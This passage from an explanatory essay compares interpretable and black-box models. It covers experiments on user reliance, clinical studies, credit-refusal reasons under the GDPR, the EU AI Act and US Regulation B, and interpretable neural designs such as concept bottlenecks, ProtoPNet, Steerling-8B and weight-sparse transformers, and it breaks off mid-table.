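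This shows that a warning works, but it is weaker evidence for overload. The clear two-feature model added only three numbers to the screen. If the amount of information were the main problem, eight coefficients should have done more harm than two. But for the three-bathroom apartment, the effect of showing coefficients didn't differ significantly between the two-feature and eight-feature models in either of the first two experiments. Visible arithmetic may instead make a wrong answer look justified. A reader who sees $1,050,000 for three bathrooms knows where the price came from and may stop asking whether it makes sense. A warning would help under either explanation.

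The participants were also members of the public who received a flat fee, so mistakes didn't reduce their pay. An estate agent would probably notice that three bathrooms is unusual for a tiny apartment. The experiments are good evidence that transparency doesn't automatically help people catch errors, but they can't show how often it would mislead a professional.

### Tests with doctors

Three studies from 2025 tested specialists' decisions. All used medical images and neural networks designed to output explanations with their predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about a scoring system or an EBM.

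*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) had ten clinicians estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations that compared parts of each image with parts of training images. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had six ophthalmologists look for early diabetic eye disease. The model adds up evidence from small patches of the retina, and to explain its predictions it drew boxes around the most suspicious patches. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) had 76 dermatologists tell melanomas from harmless moles, with and without a description of the features that supported the model's prediction.

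| Study and measure | Doctors alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Djoumessi and colleagues, accuracy | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Chanda and colleagues, balanced accuracy | | 79.9% | 82.7% |

In the first two studies, most of the improvement came from the predictions, and the explanations added little. Only the dermatologists' gain from explanations was statistically significant, and it is hard to interpret. They always got the explanations on their second look at the same images. Each judged only 16 images, so the 2.8-point gain is less than half an image per doctor. The explanations also came from a separate output of the network, so they are a poor test of a model that people can follow from input to output.

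Individual results varied widely around the averages. Explanations made 34 of the dermatologists more accurate and 20 less accurate. In the ultrasound study, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues found that nothing they knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

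Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which means following the model when its prediction is closer to the truth than the clinician's own first estimate and ignoring it when it is further away. If a fetus is 200 days old and the clinician first estimates 220, they should follow a prediction of 205 but ignore one of 240. Clinicians relied on the model appropriately 65.8% of the time with predictions alone and 69.2% of the time with explanations. The difference was not significant, but clinicians became slightly more confident with explanations.

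The clearest benefit was speed. The ophthalmologists took 11.7 seconds per image with the boxes, compared with 15.9 with predictions alone. They were also faster on images that the model had misclassified, and Djoumessi and colleagues detected no loss of accuracy on those images. But each task included only 15 of them, and three of the six doctors had co-written the study, so this doesn't prove that the boxes are harmless when the model is wrong.

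### Adding facts the model lacks

The fourth claim rests partly on an argument that needs no experiment. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already includes it and give it too little weight, a mistake that a readable formula would prevent.

Strictly, a list of the features would be enough, and a company could publish it without revealing the formula. The formula does matter for Rudin's further point that, with a black box, it is very hard to work out how far an outside fact should raise or lower the estimated risk.

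The formula for the recidivism score that RiskSLIM built can help a judge account for missing information. A 30-year-old with one prior arrest on record and none of the other listed conditions has a score of 0 and a risk of 26.9%. If the judge learns of two more arrests that the record missed, the score becomes 1 and the risk 50%. This correction is exact because prior arrests are a feature in the model. The judge can also see that the score gives no points for the seriousness of the charge, but has to decide how much it should count without help from the formula. Part of its effect may already be in the score if people charged with serious crimes tend to have more prior arrests.

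Experiments suggest that, without help, people are bad at adjusting an algorithm's forecast for information that only they have. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* studied people who predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to mix their own forecasts with the algorithm's when they should have adjusted the algorithm's only for that private information. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100, and a manager who knows about a festival worth 20 extra sales predicts 160. Averaging the two forecasts gives 130, while adding the 20 festival sales to the algorithm's forecast gives 120. In the experiment, averaging raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

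Telling people which features the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even when the algorithm remained a black box. In another experiment, steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information cut error by 34%. This is some of the best evidence that transparency improves decisions, although the useful information was the list of features.

Field trials in courts are less encouraging. According to preliminary results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), giving a judge the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomized trial in which a risk score's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone were less accurate than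 the judge's. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider literature and finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. These trials compared decisions with and without a score, so they don't isolate the effect of seeing a formula, but they suggest that a court can adopt a readable score without its decisions changing much.

### Fewer entries to get wrong

A short model has another advantage that doesn't depend on how well users understand it. Staff have to enter the facts, and each entry is a chance for a mistake. If a form has 130 entries and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

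1 - 0.99^130 = 1 - 0.27 = 0.73.

A rule list that needs only age, sex and number of prior offences has three entries, which lowers the chance of at least one error to 1 - 0.99^3, or about 3%, if each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong.

Real errors tend to cluster, since a tired clerk or a mixed-up file can spoil many entries at once. More forms would then be free of errors, but the rest would have more of them. A single mistake may also matter less in a long model, where one wrong answer among 130 might barely change the score. In the rule list, recording four prior offences instead of three can reverse the prediction.

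Still, the long form averages 1.3 errors and the short one 0.03, so the short form would produce more wrong decisions only if each of its errors were over 43 times as likely to change the outcome. The short form is also easier to check, because a judge can read its three entries aloud and ask the defendant whether they are right. Rudin mentions an argument that frequent typing errors are a form of procedural unfairness, since two people with identical histories can get different bail or parole decisions by accident.

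### Testing a model with its intended users

The results vary so much between people and tasks that an institution should test its own model with its own staff. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how strong the evidence is.

In functionally grounded evaluation, the developer measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules or features, instead of testing the model with people. This is cheap and useful for comparing drafts, but it assumes that earlier experiments have validated the stand-in.

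Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and a simplified task. For example, people might be shown a model and a case and asked what the model will predict, or what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Members of the public can often take part, which makes large samples affordable. The apartment experiments, which belong mostly at this level, show its main weakness, which is that a good result on the simplified task doesn't guarantee good decisions. People with the clear two-feature model did best on the prediction test but corrected the model's mistakes less than people with a black box did.

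Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task or a realistic part of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the model's explanations with those people give each other. A hospital with an EBM that predicts which patients will deteriorate could ask senior nurses to write short reasons for concern, then test whether the EBM's graphs help other staff as much as the nurses' notes do.

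The hospital should also include a group that sees predictions without graphs. Otherwise it might credit the graphs with an improvement that came from the predictions. It should assign cases to the groups at random, so that practice doesn't favour whichever display comes last. It should also record decisions as well as opinions.

Such a test needs many cases. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct decisions from 80% to 85%, the hospital would need about 900 decisions in each group, and more if a few doctors make them all. If the model is wrong for one patient in ten, it would be wrong in only about 90 of the decisions in each group. The hospital should therefore include extra cases that the model got wrong and report the results for them separately. Otherwise, a display that helps doctors with easy cases but hides the model's errors could look like a success.

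### What should change on the screen

The most directly tested improvement is a warning about unusual cases. When a model uses tabular data, software can compare each patient's record with the training data and flag rare values or combinations. In the apartment experiment, the researchers knew which cases were strange and warned only about those. A hospital's software would raise some false alarms, and staff who see too many of them may stop reading the warnings.

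Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking users for their own estimate before showing the prediction. This makes people look at the case first, which may explain why the clear groups did better in the third experiment. It takes time, so it makes more sense for a parole hearing than for a busy emergency department. A person who has committed to a poor first estimate may also be slow to abandon it.

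Their third suggestion is to hide the model's workings until the user asks for them. Some clinicians would welcome this. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with clinicians about software for reading heart tracings. Most had no strong wish to understand how an accurate algorithm reached its answer, and one said, "I actually want to know less". A display could show the prediction, any warning and a short list of important facts that the model leaves out. The model would remain a white box if the full formula were one click away for anyone who needs to check it.

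Users should also be able to adjust a prediction, since Bohlen and colleagues found that this made people more willing to use the model. But free adjustment lets people replace good predictions with worse ones. A sensible system would have users record which fact outside the model justifies the change and how far they think that fact should move the prediction. After a few hundred cases, the institution could check whether the adjustments had improved the predictions and whether any of these facts should be added to the model.

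## Giving reasons to the people a decision affects

A loan applicant sees only one decision, usually in a letter, so she can't learn from experience how the model behaves, as a loan officer who sees thousands of its predictions might. If the lender refuses her, she needs to know which facts counted against her and by how much, so that she can correct a wrong record or decide whether changing her circumstances is worth the effort. She also needs to know who can reverse the decision, which only the lender can tell her, whatever model it uses.

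### A refusal worked out in points

Suppose a lender uses a scoring system with four features and accepts anyone who gets at least 75 of the 110 available points. The table shows the whole model and one applicant's result.

| Feature | Points | Applicant | Her points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 40; one: 25; more: 10 | One | 25 | 15 |
| Share of credit card limit in use | Under 30%: 30; under 60%: 20; more: 5 | 70% | 5 | 25 |
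| Age of oldest account | Under 2 years: 5; under 7 years: 15; older: 25 | 4 years | 15 | 10 |
| Applications to other lenders in the past six months | None or one: 15; two or three: 10; more: 0 | Two | 10 | 5 |
| Total | | | 55 | 55 |

She is 20 points short. The reasons, in order of points lost, are her card use, the missed payment, the age of her oldest account and her recent applications. The lender doesn't have to estimate any of this, because the score is the sum of the points.

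The ranking depends on whom the lender compares her with. Counting points lost compares her with a perfect applicant, and few applicants are perfect. Suppose people who only just pass average 38 points for missed payments, 13 for card use, 16 for their oldest account and 10 for applications. Compared with them, she is 13 points behind on missed payments, 8 on card use, 1 on the account and level on applications, so the missed payment becomes the main reason. Under the official commentary on the American credit rules, a lender may compare her with people who narrowly passed or with the average of all applicants. A lender should choose one comparison in advance and use it for everybody, so that it can't switch comparisons to give an applicant the least awkward reason.

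### Changes that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. This score has four features with three ranges each, so the lender can check all 81 possible combinations.

Bringing her card use below 30% would be enough on its own, because it would add 25 points and the applicant would pass with 80. With a limit of $5,000 and a balance of $3,500, she would have to pay off just over $2,000. Alternatively, she could pay off just over $500, which would bring her card use below 60% and add 15 points, and then wait until one of her two recent applications is more than six months old, which would add the last 5. A program that searches for the smallest change would return only one of these options, and which one it returned would depend on how a programmer had weighed $1,500 against a few months' wait. If the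 applicant has the table, she can make that choice herself.

She can also find out whether a mistake changed the decision. If the missed payment is an error in her file, correcting it would give her 70 points, so the lender would still refuse her. Glenn Rodríguez could not do this calculation for the mistake on his COMPAS form.

The list of changes is valid only while the lender keeps using the current score and pass mark. If it raises the pass mark to 80 while she is waiting, the $500 option no longer works. A fair letter would therefore include a date until which the lender will honour the current table.

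Patients can use such a list to check their records, but it's a poor guide to treatment. An applicant who meets a lender's conditions gets the loan because the lender's own rule determines the outcome, but a hospital's score doesn't determine the course of an illness. If correcting a mixed-up glucose reading lowers a patient's predicted risk of diabetes from 57% to 12%, she learns that the mistake greatly affected the prediction, but not that a drug with the same effect on her glucose would lower her real risk as much.

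### What changes when the reasons come from a post hoc method

Suppose black-box model A refuses applicants who have both a missed payment and high card use, while black-box model B refuses applicants who have either. Half of all applicants have a missed payment, half have high card use, and the two are independent. Either model would refuse an applicant who has both problems.

Model A refuses 25% of applicants, so SHAP divides the remaining 75 percentage points equally between her two problems, giving each 37.5. Model B refuses 75%, which leaves 25 points, or 12.5 for each problem. In both cases a letter based on SHAP would list the same two reasons as equally important, even though she needs to fix only one problem under Model A and both under Model B. The SHAP values correctly measure how much each problem contributed to her refusal relative to the average applicant, but she probably wants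 to know what she would have to change to be approved.

A lender can get around this by running the black box again with changed facts. Each answer will be exactly right for the change tested, but the lender can't test every change. With 100 yes-or-no features there are about 10^30 combinations, so the search can cover only some of them and may miss the option that would suit her best. She also has to trust the lender's report of the result, whereas anyone can check a sum of four numbers.

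An approximation of a black box can also rely on a feature the black box never uses, as may have happened with COMPAS and race. Citing such a feature in a letter to an applicant is worse than giving her an incomplete answer, because she may spend months working on something that made no difference to the decision. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) are sceptical of what more than ten years of research on explanation methods has achieved. Their paper, *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*, was published by the research lab of the French data protection authority, which handles complaints about automated decisions.

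### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, for example where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented, but even then people can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

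Credit agencies could once argue that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to them, because they only calculate a score and another company makes the decision. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian government, explains how the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in late 2023. In a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the court held that Article 22 covers the score itself if the other company's decision depends heavily on it.

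The most important ruling on what people must be told is C-203/22, from February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts how a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the check, or at least a sufficient explanation of why it couldn't. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

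According to the CJEU, the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The person must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the court's requirement that the explanation be concise and intelligible. Giving her a complicated formula is therefore not enough. The court said it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

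If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, as Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains. That body weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The EU's Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian provision that generally ruled out access when a trade secret was at stake.

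Years before this ruling, Rudin complained that it was unclear whether European law required an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" settle part of this, because an account of principles that the model doesn't use can't meet that standard. However, the court didn't set a minimum level of fidelity. A lender with the four-feature score could probably comply by sending the table with the applicant's own values marked. It should add a sentence or two in plain language, because the table alone might confuse some people.

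### The AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly. This helps the lender or hospital directly, but the applicant or patient only indirectly. Article 86 entitles affected people themselves to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

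Article 13 doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, delays Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus didn't postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on a "high-risk AI system", and the Omnibus did postpone the article that defines those systems. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and an applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring. Until a court or regulator settles the question, the applicant would be safer relying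 on the GDPR.

Many existing models may remain exempt even after 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender that introduces a black-box model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could apparently avoid both articles for years.

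When Article 86 applies, it should reach further than the GDPR. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that it covers decisions by staff who use a system's output, if that use could substantially influence the result. On a common view, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a person genuinely reviews the case. For patients, though, Article 86 covers only certain decisions, such as emergency triage and access to public health services. It excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, a category that includes much diagnostic software.

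*AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones, and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

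The four-feature score could in some ways supply more than this. The official commentary allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, and the lender doesn't have to say what would change the outcome. "Credit card use" might therefore be an acceptable reason, even though it doesn't tell her whether she uses her card too much or too little.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, has changed its guidance on complex models several times:

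- In 2022, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, even if they don't fully understand their own models.
- In 2023, a second circular warned lenders against simply ticking reasons on the bureau's sample forms when those reasons didn't match the real ones.
- On 12 May 2025, the bureau withdrew both, along with dozens of other documents, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records.
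- On 5 May 2026, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, it issued Circular 2026-03, which again holds lenders that use machine learning responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons.

The two older circulars are therefore no longer in force, but a new one takes the same position on complex models. The duty to give reasons never lapsed, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* deals with the reasons for a refusal. One of them removes the "effects test", under which a policy could be discriminatory because of its results.

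### Should the law require a white-box model?

Each of these rules requires an explanation or a statement of reasons, but none requires a white-box model. A lender may use a black box if the explanation or statement it produces meets the standard. A white-box model is still the safer choice because its reasons come directly from the calculation, and the European wording refers to what was "actually applied" and the American to what was "actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on an approximation has to be ready to defend the approximation as well as the decision.

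Rudin has proposed two rules that go further. The stronger one would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests that selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. The weaker rule would allow the black box but require the organisation introducing it to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy they gain by using a black box, and the seller would have to at least try an interpretable method.

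*Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes at length the case that the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril made for the stronger rule in 2026. Kayser-Bril starts from Rudin's argument that explanations of a black box can't be trusted. He adds that some specialists have responded by studying users' psychology, to redesign black boxes so that they inspire trust without necessarily deserving it. In his view, legislators could require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads.

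The commercial point is persuasive, and it is a reason for legislation. If nobody can profitably sell the product that is better for the public, buyers can't be expected to find it on the market.

Lost incentives are also a concern. Rudin's remedy, a lump sum for a public model, works only if someone pays it. A mandate covering tasks that need years of expensive data collection should therefore also specify who will pay.

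Cost is a smaller objection than it first appears, at least for tabular data, because fitting an explainable boosting machine takes little computing time. The main expense is expertise, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. She replies that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time. But the lender pays the analysts, while applicants bear most of the losses from a flawed model, so many lenders won't make that investment unless they have to.

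Enforcement is the most serious problem for the stronger rule. In the heart attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the best black box's AUC was only 0.001 higher than the explainable boosting machine's. Read literally, "the same level of performance" would still allow the black box. A workable law would have to set a margin, and under the study's own margin of 0.005, the hospital would have to use the readable model. But black boxes are improving, and the obligation would disappear whenever a new one outperformed the readable model by more than the margin, even if the readable model was as good as before. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the readable model whenever it is accurate enough for the task, but somebody would have to define "enough" for each task.

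A company could also escape the stronger rule by searching carelessly for a readable model and reporting that it found none. The weaker proposal has the same loophole. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep companies careful, but outsiders can't easily check the search because they don't have the borrowers' or patients' records.

The weaker proposal is still the better place to start. It requires only one extra modelling exercise from the company, doesn't ban any product, and would give legislators evidence about where a stronger rule is justified. It would work better if companies had to file the readable model along with its accuracy, because a regulator with access to the records could then test the model and try to improve on it. For bail and parole, a three-rule list already matches COMPAS on public data, so a court system could adopt the stronger rule now.

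## Applying the principle to neural networks and language models

The columns of a loan table have meanings before anyone trains a model, but individual pixels don't. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the number at a given position may describe a bird's eye in one photograph and a patch of sky in the next. If the photographer had aimed slightly further left, nearly every number would change even though the bird was the same, so a weight on any one pixel has no stable meaning.

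Additive models have a similar problem with text, because a word's meaning can depend on the words around it. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an additive model scores film reviews, with "not" contributing -1 and "bad" contributing -2. The phrase "not bad" gets -3, although it is mild praise. A pairwise term could correct this, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, and a term that raises the score when "not" and "bad" both appear would also raise the score of "not funny, and the acting is bad". Adding up word scores works well enough for tasks such as filtering spam, where single words are strong evidence.

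For most other tasks, training has to produce both the meaningful parts and the rule that combines them. This makes it harder to check what the parts mean. A doctor who suspects that a column in a table is mislabeled can check the documentation, but the parts a network learns have none.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 and tested the design on photographs of birds, among other data. The first part of their network estimated 112 traits, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the second part used the estimates to choose among 200 species. A birdwatcher who sees that the estimated wing colour is wrong can correct it and get a new answer.

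The bottleneck made the network somewhat less accurate. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck network misidentified 19.9% when the researchers trained both parts together, and 24.3% when they trained the first part on the traits, froze it and then trained the second.

Joint training may do better partly because it allows leakage, in which the concept estimates carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Each estimate is a probability, and small differences in its value can encode other information. Suppose two species both have black wings. Joint training could produce a network that outputs 0.90 for "black wings" on images of one species and 0.99 on images of the other, and the second part could use that difference to tell them apart. A birdwatcher would read both numbers as "probably black wings" and not realize that the difference between them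 determined the answer. Separate training doesn't reward the network for encoding extra information this way, but some leakage can remain because the probabilities still vary with other things in the image.

A developer can look for leakage by rounding every estimate to 0 or 1. If accuracy drops sharply, the decimals probably carried information beyond the traits they were labeled with, though rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about those traits. Another test is to replace the estimates with the true traits. This should improve the answers, and if it makes them worse, the second part of the model was relying on something else. Without leakage, though, a model can't distinguish two species that differ only in a trait missing from the list.

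Even without leakage, the first part remains a black box. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied could recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. A network that estimates "fluid in the lung" could rely on that information too, and a doctor who sees only the name of the concept couldn't tell.

The design is easier to defend when a person can check the concepts. For example, a hospital could use a language model to extract a few facts from doctors' notes, such as the number of recent falls, and enter them in a scoring system. Whole numbers leave little room for hidden signals, and a nurse can compare each entry with the notes. The extraction is still opaque, but the nurse can spot errors in it before they affect the score.

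### Comparing an image with stored examples

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues published in 2019 with Rudin as a co-author, doesn't need named concepts. It compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. The network converts the image into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers, and measures the distance d between each patch and each prototype. It converts the distance into a similarity score:

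similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, while a squared distance of 4 gives 0.2. For each prototype, the network keeps the score of the best-matching patch. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species. The explanation therefore takes the form "this head looks like that sparrow's head", with the number of points that the resemblance added.

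The original bird model had ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and its last step was a sum. It was modestly less accurate than the same networks without prototypes, by at most 3.5 percentage points.

The comparison can mislead because the network measures similarity between lists of numbers, and two patches can have similar lists for reasons no person would recognize. When the screen shows two heads side by side, the match may depend on their shape, their colour or the texture of the background. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that compressing image files, which people hardly notice, could substantially change the similarity scores. The highlighted box can also mislead, because the numbers for one patch depend on a larger area of the image than the box covers.

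A developer can investigate a match by changing the colour or blurring the texture of the new image and recalculating the score. A user who sees only the two pictures can't do this and will probably guess the reason for the match. This may partly explain why comparisons with training images did little to improve the accuracy of clinicians' fetal age estimates in the study by Nicolson and colleagues.

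### A concept layer in a language model

The start-up Guide Labs has applied a similar idea to language in Steerling-8B, a model from early 2026 with about eight billion parameters. According to a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Steerling-8B*, the model passes its final internal state through a layer of concepts just before it produces a token. The score for each possible next token is then largely a sum of contributions from the active concepts, much as an additive model's score is a sum over features. Training also appears to push some concepts to match labels that people or software supplied.

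Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that, on text held out from training, more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts. The model's average benchmark score was higher than those of LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two models from 2023, and it used less computation. Guide Labs also says it performed within range of models trained with two to ten times as much. So the concept layer didn't prevent the model from competing with ordinary models of its size, though Steerling-8B is far behind the best models of 2026.

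Guide Labs has also looked for concepts that nobody labelled. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of them, including British spelling, "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode (the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a file). These concepts are recognizable, but most people who question a language model's answer want to know about its facts and reasoning rather than its spelling.

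The remaining 16% can decide the model's output. Suppose the model is choosing between "approve" and "refuse". The concepts contribute 4.2 points to "approve" and 4.0 to "refuse", while the rest of the network contributes 0.5 and 0.9. The model chooses "refuse" by 4.9 to 4.7, although the concepts alone would have produced "approve". A list of concepts would explain most of the score for "refuse" but not why the model chose it.

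The LessWrong contributor raises a more basic objection. If training rewards the concept layer for matching labels, the model may come to look interpretable without those concepts actually causing its decisions. This is the leakage problem on a larger scale. Even a high share of the contribution doesn't settle whether a given concept causes the model's decisions. That requires suppressing the concept and checking whether the output changes as its name implies, then suppressing unrelated concepts for comparison.

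In June 2026, the company launched a product based on the model, available by invitation as a research preview. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a platform that runs a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions and lets users trace output back to the input and the training data. Tracing a sentence to its likely sources could be very useful to someone checking a fact, but it doesn't show how the network turned those sources into the sentence.

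### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

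Researchers tested sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged a model's performance on that task.

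One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The model then predicts the matching mark.

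A person can follow this from input to output. The researchers used another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit finds the depth of a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Suppose it predicts two closing brackets when the average exceeds 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this error, including in similarly capable dense models. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite error.

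These are some of the best examples of a readable mechanism in a language model, but the researchers chose them. Gao and colleagues picked three tasks that looked simple, and interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

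Sparse models need far more computation than any model on tabular data. Training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The researchers have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. They hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between the two at each layer. They changed the quotation type in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark.

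### Outside tests of the sparse models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a meaning beyond a chosen task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the rise to 0.0009, 10% of the effect lies outside the rule. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the effect, leave at most 25% outside it, and apply to no more than half of the text.

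| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on the text used to write it | Weights with a rule that reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The sparse models did much better than the dense ones, which supports OpenAI's main claim, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had no reliable short rule. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had one. A rule also shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The first column shows why rules need testing on new text, since even the dense models seemed fairly readable when a rule was tested on the text that had suggested it.

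*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but also found evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the full models compute. This can happen because the search looks for a small circuit that does the task well with everything else frozen, and that circuit may do the task in a way that the whole network doesn't. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing parts is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one. The predicted errors on long lists are better evidence for the bracket circuit, because they also occurred in the full model.

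### How the designs meet Lipton's tests

A model is transparent in all three of Lipton's senses if a person can work through its whole calculation, each of its parts has a meaning, and its training has mathematical guarantees.

| Design | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
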